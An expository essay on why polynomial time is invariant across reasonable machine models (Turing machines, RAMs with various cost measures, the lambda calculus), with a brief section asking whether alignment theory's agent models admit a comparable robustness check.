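# Why polynomial time does not depend on the machine, and whether theories of AI agents have anything comparable

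## The problem of results that depend on the machine

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Theorists measure time by counting the steps a machine takes, so their results start from a machine, usually an abstract one whose steps a person could count on paper. The count depends on which machine they choose, and a problem that takes about a thousand steps on one may take about a million on another.

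The theory handles this with a coarser notion, polynomial time. A machine solves a problem in polynomial time if its step count stays below some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube, up to a constant factor. Switching from one ordinary machine to another can change which power a problem requires, but not whether it can be solved in polynomial time, so complexity theorists can combine their results without first agreeing on a machine. Alignment theory, the mathematical side of the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, also starts from abstract models, but it is far less clear what those models have in common.

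### Problems, inputs and running time

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that applies to infinitely many inputs, such as "Is this number prime?" or "Does this string read the same backwards?" In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) identify a decision problem with the set of strings of zeros and ones for which the answer is yes. The theory also represents numbers, graphs and matrices as strings, so 34 becomes 100010.

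The input length, n, is the number of symbols in that string, which is easy to confuse with the size of the number the string stands for. A number with 100 decimal digits has a length of only about 330 when written in zeros and ones, but testing whether it is prime by trying every divisor up to its square root may take around 10^50 divisions. The maximum number of divisions grows only as the square root of the number being tested, but this is exponential in n.

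The running time T(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine takes on any input of length n. If a machine is fast on every string of length 1,000 except one, T(1,000) is the number of steps it takes on that one.

Theorists usually state running times in big-O notation, where f(n) = O(g(n)) means that, for some constant c, f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for all large enough n. For example, 100n² + 24n + 2 log n is O(n²), because the constant absorbs the 100 and n² outgrows the other terms. Ω gives a lower bound, so f(n) = Ω(n²) means that f grows at least as fast as n², up to a constant factor.

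For Turing machines, a theorem justifies ignoring constant factors in running time. Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, showed how to double a machine's speed by packing two neighbouring symbols into one symbol of a larger alphabet and giving the control more states, so that one step does the work of two. Repeating this can speed the machine up by any constant factor, though not below the time it takes to read the input. A factor of 100 in running time therefore depends mostly on the size of the machine chosen, and little on the problem.

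### The machines

A Turing machine has a finite control, which is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a tape of cells with a head over one of them. At each step, the machine looks up the current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table, which gives the symbol to write, how the head moves (at most one cell) and the next state. For example, a machine can decide whether a string contains an even number of ones using two working states, "even so far" and "odd so far". The head sweeps right once and the control switches state at each 1, which takes about n steps for a string of length n.

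A multitape Turing machine has one control and several tapes, each with a head that moves independently. To decide whether a string consists of some ones followed by equally many zeros, the machine copies the ones to its second tape, then moves the second head back one cell for each zero the first head reads, and checks that the zeros and the copied ones run out together. This again takes about n steps.

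The random-access machine, or RAM, is closer to a real computer. It has numbered registers that hold integers, and an instruction can reach any register directly by its address. Reading register 500 takes one instruction, while a tape head that starts at cell 1 has to move 499 cells to reach cell 500. The difference affects well-known results. Merge sort sorts n items in O(n log n) steps on a RAM, but *Modeling running time* (2019), a chapter of a textbook on theoretical computer science, points out that no Turing machine can carry it out within that bound.

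P is the class of decision problems that a machine can solve in O(n^c) steps for some constant c. Deciding whether a network has a route between two points shorter than a given length is in P. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding whether it has a route between them that is longer than a given length and visits no point twice. Defining P requires choosing a machine. *Modeling running time* uses the single-tape Turing machine, while Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, use the multitape one, but both definitions give the same class.

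### Palindromes on two tapes and on one

A palindrome is a string that reads the same in both directions, such as 0110. A second tape makes palindromes easy to recognise. Arora and Barak describe a machine with an input tape, a work tape, and a third tape used only for writing the answer. It copies the input to the work tape, returns the input head to the start while the work head stays at the end, and then moves the two heads in opposite directions, comparing symbols. This takes three passes over the input, or about 3n steps for an input of length n.

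On one tape, the natural method is to remember the first symbol, erase it, move to the far end, compare the last symbol with the remembered one, erase the last symbol, move back, and repeat on what remains. The passes get shorter as the string shrinks, and together they take about n²/2 steps. Ignoring constants, an input of 1,000 symbols takes about 1,000 steps on two tapes and about 1,000,000 on one. Doubling the input length doubles the number of steps on two tapes and quadruples it on one.

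A cleverer one-tape machine could improve on this only by a constant factor, because every one-tape machine that recognises palindromes needs Ω(n²) steps. *Old Ideas and Lower Bounds on SAT* (2010), a post on a complexity theory blog, credits this result to Hennie, whose proof dates from 1965. The lecture handout *Time lower bound for palindromes* (2008) explains informally that the symbols to compare lie far apart and the head can carry only a little information on each trip.

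We can turn this into a count. If the machine has 16 states, then each time the head crosses the boundary between two cells, it carries only the current state, which is at most 4 bits of information. Consider inputs that consist of an arbitrary string x of n/3 bits, then n/3 zeros, then x reversed. For any boundary among the zeros, the crossing sequence is the list, in order, of the states in which the head crosses it.

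Suppose two different strings x and y gave the same crossing sequence at that boundary. We could then cut both tapes there and join the left part of the x input to the right part of the y input. On each side of the joined tape, the machine would behave exactly as it did on the original, because the crossing sequence contains all the information that passes between the two sides. So the machine would accept. But the joined string begins with x and ends with y reversed, so it is not a palindrome.

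Each of the 2^(n/3) possible strings x therefore needs a different crossing sequence, and at 4 bits per crossing most of them need close to n/12 crossings. The same holds at each of the n/3 boundaries among the zeros. Multiplying the crossings by the boundaries gives roughly n²/36 steps on some input, or about 28,000 for n = 1,000. A machine with 256 states carries 8 bits per crossing, which halves that figure. The number of steps still grows with the square of n on every machine, because a machine's number of states stays fixed while n grows.

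Katz, in *Lower Bounds via Crossing Sequence Arguments*, presents the argument as one of the rare cases in which complexity theorists can prove a direct lower bound, and it depends heavily on the machine having a single tape. For multitape machines, according to *Old Ideas and Lower Bounds on SAT*, nobody had by 2010 proved a lower bound above linear for any natural problem solvable in polynomial time. The n² bound is correct for palindromes on one tape, but anyone who quoted it as the difficulty of palindromes in general would be wrong by a factor of n once a second tape was available.

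### Three papers of 1965

Hartmanis and Stearns proposed to classify problems by running time on a multitape Turing machine. They worked mainly with infinite sequences of digits, and asked how fast a machine could print them. Each time bound T defines a class, and they proved that a sufficiently large increase in T always adds problems to the class. They chose the multitape machine because they considered digital computers, slightly idealised, to be machines of that type. They also checked other choices, and found that one tape can do in time T² whatever several tapes can do in time T. They left open whether any problem needs the square. Recognising palindromes does, up to a constant factor. Their scheme treats polynomial time bounds, such as n² and n³, no differently from any others.

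In *An Overview of Computational Complexity*, Cook (1983) stresses the word "intrinsic" in the title of Alan Cobham's paper *The Intrinsic Computational Difficulty of Functions*, because Cobham wanted a theory that did not depend on the machine. Cobham asked whether multiplication is harder than addition, and thought that nobody could answer until the theory was better developed. The answer has proved sensitive to the machine. When Cook wrote, the fastest known multiplication on a multitape machine took O(n log n log log n) steps, but Arnold Schönhage had shown that a different device, which rearranges its own storage as it runs, could multiply in linear time. Cook concluded that either multiplication is easier than people had thought or Schönhage's machines cheat.

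Cobham proposed studying the functions that a machine can compute in time polynomial in the length of the numbers involved. He observed that this class stays the same from one variant of the Turing machine to another, and he also characterised it without mentioning machines. The palindrome gap shows why the class doesn't change. Moving from many tapes to one can square the running time, turning n into n² or n³ into n⁶, but the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

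Jack Edmonds arrived at the same class by working on a single problem, which was to choose as many links in a network as possible so that no two share an endpoint. Pairing up people who are willing to share a room is an example. Graph theorists understood such matchings well, but as Ladha and colleagues recount, their theory offered no way to find one except brute-force search. Edmonds gave an algorithm whose difficulty grows only "algebraically" with the size of the network, and he had to explain why that was worth having, since brute force also finishes eventually. He called such algorithms "good". Cook credits him with the first statement in print that polynomial time roughly corresponds to what is tractable. Richard Karp later named the class P.

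The claim that polynomial time does not vary with the machine is historically linked to what is now called the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, that the problems people can feasibly solve are those in P. The first could be true and the second false, since an n^100 algorithm takes polynomial time on every machine but is too slow to be useful. Ladha and colleagues find that neither Cobham nor Edmonds insisted on the thesis.

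### Why alignment theory faces a similar question

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what the people responsible for them intend. Many researchers study it by experimenting on existing systems. Alignment theorists instead use definitions and proofs to study questions such as whether a system that pursues a goal would let its operators switch it off. These questions cover a whole range of systems, including some that nobody has built. To prove anything about them, theorists need an agent model, which is a mathematical description of something that forms expectations, chooses actions or pursues goals. Candidate models differ widely, and include AIXI, an idealised maximiser of reward; logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences; and trained networks, whose behaviour results from optimisation on data. A theorem about one of these might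 hold for agents in general, or it might depend on the choice of model, as the n² time for palindromes depends on the choice of machine.

### A check in four steps

Cobham's observation belongs to a procedure that a theorist can try on any field whose results begin with a choice of model.

1. Fix the models and their costs. Cobham already asked what counts as a "step", and Cook's view nearly twenty years later was that no single answer had emerged, so each machine needs its own stated price list. For agent models even the kind of cost is open: it could be computing time, lost reward or errors in prediction.

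2. Translate in both directions and bound the loss. A one-tape machine already is a multitape machine that happens to have one tape, so that direction is free, and the return trip costs at most a square. Both directions matter. A machine with a magic instruction that answers any question in one step could imitate a Turing machine perfectly well, but nobody would call the two equivalent, because the Turing machine cannot imitate it in return.

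3. Defend the choice of models. The magic machine has to go, and "it spoils the theorem" is a poor reason for excluding it. Cook's suspicion about Schönhage's machines calls for a judgement of this sort. So does the quantum computer, which Arora and Barak name as a possible exception to the claim that Turing machines can simulate every physically realisable computer with little loss of efficiency.

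4. Find out which claims survive. "Palindromes are in P" survives the move from two tapes to one, and "palindromes take linear time" does not. In general a claim carries over if it is coarser than the loss in translation and concerns something that the translation preserves. The second condition is likely to be the harder one for agents. A translation between two agent models that preserved every prediction and ignored goals would carry over theorems about forecasting, and would leave open whether either agent lets itself be switched off.

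## Pricing a step and simulating one machine on another

Each step of a Turing machine handles one symbol per tape, so each step counts as one unit of time. On a RAM, one instruction can add two numbers of three digits or two numbers of three million digits, and theorists have to decide whether both additions count as the same amount of time. If they count time the wrong way, the RAM and the Turing machine will solve different sets of problems in polynomial time.

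### A RAM with a price list

*Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) defines a model meant to be closer to real computers than the multitape Turing machine, which theorists usually used to state their general results. The model specifies which arithmetic operations the machine can perform and how long a number it can hold, details that people analysing algorithms for real computers often left out.

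Their RAM has infinitely many registers, X0, X1, X2 and so on, each holding an integer of any size. It runs a fixed program built from eight types of instruction. The instruction costs are defined in terms of a function l(n), which is roughly the time it takes to store the number n.

| Instruction | Cost |
|---|---|
| Xi ← C (put the constant C into register i) | 1 |
| Xi ← Xj + Xk | l(Xj) + l(Xk) |
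| Xi ← Xj − Xk | l(Xj) + l(Xk) |
| Xi ← X[Xj] | l(Xj) + l(X[Xj]) |
| X[Xi] ← Xj | l(Xi) + l(Xj) |
| Jump to line m if Xj > 0 | l(Xj) |
| Read the next input number into Xi | l(input) |
| Print Xi | l(Xi) |

X[Xj] means the register whose number is in register j. If register 1 holds 5, then X2 ← X[X1] copies the contents of register 5 into register 2. A finite program can refer directly to only finitely many registers, so it needs these indirect instructions to use more registers as its inputs get longer.

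Cook and Reckhow consider two choices of l. Under unit cost, l(n) is always 1. Under logarithmic cost, l(n) is log₂|n| rounded up, with a minimum of 1, which is close to the number of bits in n. Adding a million to itself takes 2 units of time under unit cost and 40 under logarithmic cost, because l(1,000,000) is 20 under the latter. Most theorists count the whole instruction as 1 under unit cost, which changes the total only by a constant factor. Cook and Reckhow prefer logarithmic cost because a register can hold an arbitrarily large integer, while a real computer has words of fixed length and would have to spread a large number over many of them.

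They left out multiplication because a program can quickly build it from additions and none of their algorithms needs it. To compute 13x, for example, a program doubles x three times to get 2x, 4x and 8x, then adds x, 4x and 8x. Multiplying two b-bit numbers this way takes roughly b doublings and at most b additions. A multiplication instruction that counts as one step therefore seems to save only a modest factor, but the saving compounds when a program multiplies its own results.

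Real computers also keep their programs in memory and can rewrite them while running. Cook and Reckhow checked whether this adds speed. They defined a stored-program machine that has no indirect instructions and reaches a new register by changing the address inside one of its own instructions. It needs at most six instructions to reproduce one RAM instruction, and a RAM can simulate it by interpreting the stored program. Each simulation slows the computation by at most a constant factor, so storing the program in memory doesn't change which problems can be solved in polynomial time.

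### Doubling and squaring

Adding a register to itself doubles its value. A program that starts with 1 and doubles n times reaches 2^n, which has n + 1 bits. A program that starts with 2 and squares n times reaches 2^(2^n), which has 2^n + 1 bits. After 40 steps, doubling gives a number with 41 bits, and squaring gives one with more than 10^12 bits. Cook pointed out that after 100 squarings, all the world's storage could not hold the result.

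Under unit cost, those n squarings count as n steps. Under logarithmic cost, which counts the bits each operation handles, the same program takes time proportional to 2^n, according to the textbook chapter *Random Access Machines*. The two measures give similar totals for many ordinary programs, where the numbers stay short, but they differ exponentially for this one.

Under logarithmic cost, doubling a number of b bits takes about 2b units of time, so working up from one bit to b bits takes about 2 + 4 + ... + 2b, or roughly b². Repeated doubling for time T therefore produces a number of only about √T bits. Cook and Reckhow proved that no program on their machine can do much better. If the inputs are only 0, 1 and 2, the largest number that a program can produce in time T is at most 2^(2√T) times the length of the program. For T = 10,000, that limit is about 200 bits plus a few for the program's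 length.

### When multiplication costs one unit

The obvious way to find out whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true is to try all 2^n combinations of values. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method on a Turing machine. But a RAM can solve the problem in a polynomial number of instructions if each multiplication counts as one step, however long the numbers are, and if it can also combine two numbers bit by bit with AND and OR.

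Take three variables, a, b and c. Repeated squaring gives 2, 4 and 16, and adding 1 to each gives 3, 5 and 17. Multiplying these in pairs gives three numbers, shown here with eight bits each:

| Variable | Product | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 × 5 = 15 | 00001111 |
| b | 3 × 17 = 51 | 00110011 |
| c | 5 × 17 = 85 | 01010101 |

The eight columns of bits are the eight combinations of values for a, b and c, so each instruction works on all eight combinations at once. To test the formula "(a or b) and not c", the program combines the first two numbers with OR, which gives 00111111. Subtracting c's number, 85, from 255 flips every bit and gives 10101010. Combining the two results with AND gives 00101010, which is not zero, so the formula can be true. The three ones mark the combinations that make it true.

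With 40 variables, the numbers have over 10^12 bits, but preparing them takes only about 40 squarings and at most 1,600 multiplications. After that, the program needs one instruction for each "and", "or" and "not" in the formula.

The method extends to formulas with quantifiers, such as "for every a there is some b for which ...". To test whether some value of c makes the formula true, the program multiplies the result by 2, which shifts its bits one place to the left, and combines the shifted copy with the original using OR. To test whether every value of c does, it uses AND instead. It then repeats the step for b, multiplying by 4, and for a, multiplying by 16. The answer ends up in the leading bit of the eight.

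Quantified formulas are important because every problem in PSPACE translates into one in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of decision problems that a Turing machine can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. It contains P, and most theorists believe that it is much larger, although nobody has proved this. *A Computation Model with Automatic Functions and Relations as Primitive Operations* (2022) recounts that Juris Hartmanis and Janos Simon published a proof in 1974 that a unit-cost RAM with bitwise logic and multiplication can decide every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. If PSPACE is larger than P, this RAM can solve some problems in polynomial time that a Turing machine cannot.

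The failure comes from combining multiplication with bitwise instructions. The squarings produce long numbers, and the bitwise instructions operate on their individual bits. *Program algebra for random access machine programs* (2020) points out that if the RAM has addition and bitwise logic but no multiplication, its running times stay within a polynomial of a Turing machine's, because a multitape machine can carry out each logical instruction in time proportional to the length of the numbers. Addition and multiplication without bitwise logic are also fairly harmless. *A Computation Model with Automatic Functions and Relations as Primitive Operations* reports Arnold Schönhage's proof that a Turing machine that can toss coins can decide in polynomial time anything that such a RAM can. For example, the coin-tossing machine can compare two enormous numbers through their remainders on division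 by a random prime, without writing either number out.

Integer division gives a program another way to access the digits of long numbers. According to *Recursion schemes, discrete differential equations and characterization of polynomial time computation* (2018), a unit-cost RAM with addition and subtraction computes exactly the same functions in polynomial time as a Turing machine. If it also has multiplication and division, it can compute in polynomial time exactly the functions that a Turing machine can compute in polynomial space.

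Other instruction sets are more extreme. A left shift by x places multiplies a number by 2^x, so a program that starts with 1 and repeatedly shifts 1 left by its latest result gets 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 65,537 bits. Brand (2013), in *Computing with and without arbitrary large numbers*, found an error in the classical proof that a machine with addition, left shifts and bitwise logic still solves exactly the PSPACE problems in polynomial time, and gave a new proof. He also showed that adding exact division makes the machine far more powerful than earlier work had claimed. If this machine receives one extra number as input, which only has to be large enough, it can solve in a bounded number of steps any problem that a Turing machine can solve.

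Factoring is a more familiar example. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers on a Turing machine, and a widely used form of encryption depends on this. In *Factoring Numbers in O(log n) Arithmetic Steps*, Shamir (1977) counted each addition, subtraction, multiplication and integer division as one step, and showed that a program can then find a factor of N in a number of steps proportional to the number of bits in N.

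His method looks for the smallest i such that N divides i!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to i. For any composite N above 4, the greatest common divisor of N and this i is greater than 1 and smaller than N. For N = 18, the smallest i is 6, because 18 divides 6! = 720 but not 5! = 120, and the greatest common divisor of 18 and 6 is 6. Once N divides one factorial, it divides all the later ones, so the program can find i by repeatedly halving its search range.

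To do this quickly, the program has to compute huge factorials in a few steps. For even i, i! equals the square of (i/2)! multiplied by the number of ways to choose i/2 things out of i. Shamir gets that number from the middle digits of a power. For example, 101⁴ in decimal notation is 104060401. Split into two-digit blocks, this is 1, 04, 06, 04, 01, and the middle block, 6, is the number of ways to choose 2 things out of 4. So 4! is 6 × (2!)² = 24. The program computes the power by repeated squaring and extracts the block by integer division.

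If N has 100 decimal digits, the number of steps is a modest multiple of 332, the number of bits in N. But the registers have to hold numbers whose length grows as N², which for this N is about 10^200 bits. Shamir said that his result does not put factoring in polynomial time on a Turing machine, because the method takes exponentially many operations on individual bits.

### Two ways to repair the prices

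Logarithmic cost solves the problem even if multiplication stays in the instruction set. The time counted for a multiplication includes the lengths of both factors, and the product has at most about as many bits as the two factors together. A computation that runs in time T therefore never produces a number much longer than T bits. *Random Access Machines* shows that a multitape Turing machine can simulate a logarithmic-cost RAM with multiplication and division in time O(T³).

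These measures of time are still unsuitable for some purposes. *How Fast Can We Multiply Large Integers on an Actual Computer?* (2014) observes that the study of multiplication becomes trivial if a single instruction can multiply two n-bit numbers in time proportional to n. Cook, who had proposed the logarithmic measure, later wrote that it works but is not completely convincing.

Another approach, which he described as more popular, keeps unit cost but limits the size of the numbers, for example to a fixed polynomial in the size of the input. *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing, a Robust and Extensive Complexity Class* (2025) uses a strict version, in which every register holds a number below cN for some constant c. With c = 2 and N equal to a million, a register has 21 bits, so no program can produce a 10^12-bit number in a register by repeated squaring.

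When the numbers are this short, including multiplication on the list matters much less. *Which arithmetic operations can be performed in constant time in the RAM* (2022) proves that a RAM whose only arithmetic instruction is addition can also subtract, multiply and divide in constant time, after a linear-time preparation. So even the class of problems solvable in linear time doesn't depend on which of these operations are built in, as long as addition is.

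### Putting a RAM on Turing tapes

Cook and Reckhow proved that if a RAM without multiplication decides a problem within time T, where T is greater than n, then some multitape Turing machine decides the same problem within time T² if the RAM's time is measured by logarithmic cost, and within T³ if it is measured by unit cost. The T³ bound that Ladha and colleagues quote for simulating a RAM is the unit-cost figure, so it depends on leaving multiplication out.

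Simulating a RAM on a Turing machine is difficult because a RAM can reach any register directly, while a tape head has to move along the tape to it. The Turing machine also cannot reserve a fixed stretch of tape for each register, because the number in a register may grow and a program that has used only three registers may next write to register 1,000,000. *Beyond Bits* (2026), an introduction to computation with real numbers, omits a simulation of this kind because explaining all the tricks might take several lectures. The main idea for the simple RAM of 1973 fits on a page.

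The Turing machine keeps a list on one of its tapes, with an entry for every register that the RAM has written to so far. Each entry consists of a star, the register's address in binary, a hash sign, and the register's content in binary. The entries are in increasing order of address. A register without an entry contains 0, as all registers do at the start.

Suppose that register 1 holds 5, register 2 holds 3 and register 5 holds 12. Leaving out the marker at the left end, the tape reads:

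```
*1#101*10#11*101#1100
```

The RAM now executes X2 ← X[X1], which takes the content of the register whose number is in register 1 and copies it into register 2. The Turing machine simulates this in three rounds.

In the first round, the head scans from the left end for address 1. It finds the address in the first entry and copies that entry's content, 101, to a second tape. This is 5 in binary, and it now serves as an address.

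In the second round, the head returns to the left end and compares each address on the list with 101. The first two addresses, 1 and 10, don't match, but the third does, so the machine copies its content, 1100, to a third tape.

In the last round, the machine goes back to the entry for address 10 and has to replace 11 with 1100. The new content is two symbols longer and would overwrite the next entry. The machine therefore copies everything to the right of the old content to a spare tape, writes 1100, and copies the rest back after it:

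```
*1#101*10#1100*101#1100
```

The instruction's logarithmic cost on the RAM is 7 units, 3 for the 5 and 4 for the 12. The Turing machine's main head makes somewhat more than 100 moves. If register 5 had not been on the list, the machine would have treated its content as 0. The machine writes to an unlisted register by inserting a new entry with the same copying method.

Each search takes time proportional to the length of the list. When the machine compares the target address with an entry, it stops at the first difference and rewinds the second tape, which takes no longer than reading the entry. The other instructions need similar passes. To add two numbers, the machine copies them to separate tapes and adds them bit by bit, starting from the last bit and carrying as needed. So every RAM instruction takes a small, fixed number of passes, and the total time depends on how long the list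 can get.

Cook and Reckhow bound this length in a lemma. Each instruction changes at most one register, so it adds or replaces at most one entry. The length of the new content is at most a constant times the instruction's logarithmic cost. For an addition, this holds because the sum has at most about as many bits as the two numbers together, and the cost includes the lengths of both numbers.

The time charged for an instruction also has to cover the length of the address. If the program names the register directly, the address is part of the program and has a fixed length. If the instruction is X[Xi] ← Xj, the address is the number in register i, and the RAM is charged l(Xi) for it. Without that charge, a program could put a 1 into a register with a 1,000-bit address and add about 1,000 symbols to the list while being charged a single unit. Since the total charge is at most T, the list never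 has more than a constant times T symbols.

Under unit cost, an instruction counts as one step however long its result is. Apart from loading constants, each instruction at most doubles the largest number in the registers. After T instructions, the largest number is at most around 2^T, so values and addresses each have at most about T bits. The RAM can write to at most T registers, so the list has at most about T entries of length proportional to T, or O(T²) symbols. With T = 1,000, that is up to 1,000 entries of about 2,000 bits each.

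The RAM carries out at most T instructions, and simulating each one takes a fixed number of passes over the list. At logarithmic cost, each pass has length O(T), so the simulation takes O(T²) steps. At unit cost, each pass has length O(T²), so it takes O(T³) steps. The speed-up theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns then removes the constant factors.

The proof also shows what goes wrong with unit-cost multiplication. One multiplication can double the number of bits, so after T instructions a single register may hold about 2^T bits. The Turing machine would still need only a few passes to find the register, but each pass could take exponential time.

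### Putting a Turing machine on a RAM

In the other direction, Cook and Reckhow show that a RAM can simulate T steps of a multitape Turing machine in time O(T · l(T)). The RAM stores one tape symbol per register. It uses two arrays for each tape, one for the cells to the left of the starting position and one for the cells to the right, and keeps each head's position in a register. The Turing machine's table of rules becomes part of the RAM's program.

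Since the registers form a single row, the arrays have to share it. Three tapes need six arrays, and cell j of array i goes into register 7j + i, which leaves every seventh register free for the program's other variables. The program computes each address by adding j to i seven times, so the number of steps doesn't depend on how many cells the tape has in use.

A head can move at most T cells from its starting position in T steps, so the numbers in these addresses are at most about T, and handling them takes a constant times l(T) units of time per step. If T is a million, l(T) is 20, and the simulation takes around 20 million units times a constant. Under unit cost, the factor of 20 disappears, and the RAM is slower than the Turing machine by only a constant factor.

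### From many tapes to one, and to two

A machine with one tape can simulate a machine with several by using each cell to store the symbol at that position on every original tape, along with a mark for each head there. This requires a larger alphabet. With three tapes and three symbols per tape, a cell has to distinguish 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, because each tape has one of three symbols at that position, with or without a head on it.

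*Beyond Bits* describes how the machine simulates one step. It scans the tape for the marked symbols, stores them in its control, and uses them to determine what the original machine would do. It then makes another pass to change those symbols and move the marks. After t steps, all the marks are within t cells of the start, so the two passes take about 4t moves. Over T steps, this adds up to about 2T² moves. The O(T²) bound goes back to Hartmanis and Stearns, and the palindrome problem shows that a quadratic slowdown is sometimes unavoidable.

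The one-tape machine is slow because its head has to travel between marks that may be far apart. Hennie and Stearns, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (1966), found that a machine with two tapes can avoid most of this travel and finish in O(T log T) steps. When T is one million, log₂ T is about 20, so this comes to about 20 million steps times a constant, whereas T² is 10^12.

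Their machine also stores all the original tapes as tracks on one tape, but keeps every simulated head over the same column, the home column. When a simulated head moves one cell to the left, the machine slides that track's contents to the right. Sliding the whole track at every step would again take about T² moves, so the machine slides only the symbols near the home column and uses spare space on the track to make room for them.

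On each side of the home column, the columns are grouped into areas of width 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every track has two levels in each area, and at the start the lower level is full and the upper one is empty. When a symbol leaves the home column, it moves into spare space on one side, and the symbol that replaces it leaves a gap on the other. The machine keeps each level of an area either completely full or completely empty.

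If the two nearest areas on the left are empty when the home column needs a symbol, the machine takes a whole level of four symbols from the third area. One goes into the home column, and the other three exactly fill the lower levels of the first two areas, which have one and two columns. The machine rearranges the surplus symbols on the right in the same way. It holds the symbols on the second tape during the move, so it can copy them in bulk instead of going back and forth for each one.

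Reorganising the first i areas takes time proportional to 2^i. The nearer areas then have symbols to supply and space to receive more, so the machine can't need another reorganisation that large for some time. Hennie and Stearns prove that reorganisations of exactly i areas happen at most T/2^(i−2) times in T steps. Counting in binary is similar, since the last bit changes every time, the one before it every second time and the one before that every fourth time. Multiplying the maximum number of reorganisations by the time each takes gives a constant times T for every i. No reorganisation reaches further than about log₂ T + 2 areas in T steps, so the total is O(T log T).

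They also found that this method does take about T log T steps in the worst case, for example when a head keeps moving in the same direction. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) starts from a later version of the simulation, in which the head movements depend only on the length of the input. Because these movements are predictable, the proof can divide a long computation into blocks and work out which blocks depend on which. The paper shows that a machine can reproduce t steps of a multitape Turing machine using only about √(t log t) memory.

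### Combining the simulations

Suppose that a program decides a problem in time n² on a RAM with logarithmic cost. A multitape Turing machine can do it in the square of that time, (n²)² = n⁴. Moving from many tapes to one squares the time again and gives n⁸. For an input of length 100, with constant factors left out and at a billion steps per second, the figures are:

| Machine | Time bound | Steps for n = 100 | Duration |
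|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, logarithmic cost | n² | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
| Turing machine, many tapes | n⁴ | 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| Turing machine, two tapes | n⁴ log(n⁴) | 2.7 × 10⁹ | about 3 seconds |
| Turing machine, one tape | n⁸ | 10¹⁶ | about 4 months |

If the original n² had counted unit-cost steps on a RAM without multiplication, the bounds would be n⁶ on many tapes and n¹² on one, and the one-tape computation would take about 30 million years. The choice of machine therefore matters a great deal to anyone who wants to run the program.

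These figures are upper limits, and a chain of simulations can overstate the time that a problem needs. We started with a RAM program that takes n², but simulating the one-tape machine back on a RAM gives a bound of about n⁸ log n. Proving a bound in two stages can also loosen it. For a unit-cost RAM without multiplication, *Random Access Machines* gives O(T⁴) on a multitape Turing machine. It first converts unit cost to logarithmic cost, which can turn T into T², and then squares the time again to move to tapes. Cook and Reckhow measured the length of the list directly and got T³. In practice the losses between the usual models are moderate, and Cook judged that each can generally simulate any other by at most squaring the time.

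A polynomial-time program stays polynomial through any fixed number of such simulations, because each one multiplies the exponent by a constant. If a program takes at most a·n^p steps and a simulation turns T steps into at most c·T^k, the result takes at most c·a^k·n^(pk) steps. Since a, c, p and k are constants, this is another polynomial in n, and the same reasoning applies to the next simulation. For example, ten squarings in a row turn n² into n^2048, which is still a polynomial. Logarithmic factors also keep the time polynomial, since T log T is smaller than T².

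The chain's length has to be fixed in advance. If it grew with the input, so that a machine went through log₂ n squarings on an input of length n, n² steps would become n^(2n), which grows faster than 2^n. A single exponential simulation is also enough to leave polynomial time, because it can turn n² steps into 2^(n²). No known simulation of a RAM with unit-cost multiplication and bitwise logic on a Turing machine is essentially better than exponential.

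## Deciding which machines count as reasonable

When complexity theorists say that polynomial time is the same on every machine, they mean every "reasonable" machine. This excludes some machines, such as the RAM that multiplies numbers of any length in one step. Theorists need a better reason for excluding a machine than that including it would make the claim false.

### The invariance thesis

In 1984, Slot and van Emde Boas proposed that reasonable machines can simulate one another with polynomial overhead in time and constant-factor overhead in space. This is the strong form of the invariance thesis. The weak form, also called the extended Church–Turing thesis, drops the condition on space. According to van Emde Boas's *Turing Machines for Dummies* (2012), the usual variants of the Turing machine meet both conditions. These variants include machines with several heads on one tape, machines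 with multidimensional tapes, and machines whose heads can jump to one another's position in constant time.

The weak form is enough to make P independent of the machine. The condition on space matters for classes that limit memory. If a simulation needed log n times as much memory as the original, a problem that one machine solves with n cells might take n log n cells on another, and theorists couldn't speak of "linear space" without naming a machine.

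The Cobham–Edmonds thesis identifies the feasible problems with those in P. The invariance thesis is a separate claim, but it makes P a better candidate for feasibility than most classes. The class of problems solvable in O(n²) steps, for example, changes from machine to machine, so nobody could identify it with feasible computation in general.

Neither thesis is a theorem, because "reasonable" and "feasible" have no agreed mathematical definition. In practice, theorists accept Turing machines as reasonable and then ask which other machines can simulate them, and be simulated by them, with at most a polynomial slowdown.

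### The lambda calculus

For a long time, nobody knew whether the lambda calculus was reasonable. Alonzo Church's calculus has only functions and their arguments, with no tape, registers or built-in numbers. The term λx.M is the function that takes an argument x and returns M, and writing two terms side by side applies the first to the second. A beta step carries out one application, turning (λx.M)N into M with N in place of x. For example, (λx.yxx)z becomes yzz. The calculus can express every computation a Turing machine can carry out, and functional programming languages build on it.

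The obvious way to measure time is to count beta steps. Dal Lago and Martini, in *An Invariant Cost Model for the Lambda Calculus*, called this naive, because one step can copy a long argument many times. A family of terms in Accattoli and Dal Lago (2018), *Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed (Long Version)* shows how bad this can get. The family starts with yxx. To get from one term to the next, put the current term M into (λx.M)(yxx), which adds only four letters. The term that results from doing this n times takes n beta steps to evaluate:

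| Beta steps | Final result | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yxx | 3 |
| 1 | y(yxx)(yxx) | 7 |
| 2 | y(y(yxx)(yxx))(y(yxx)(yxx)) | 15 |

Each result contains the previous one twice. After 40 steps, a term that started with fewer than 200 letters has more than 4 × 10^12 letters. A Turing machine couldn't write that down in polynomial time, so the calculus appears to have the same fault as the RAM with unit-cost multiplication.

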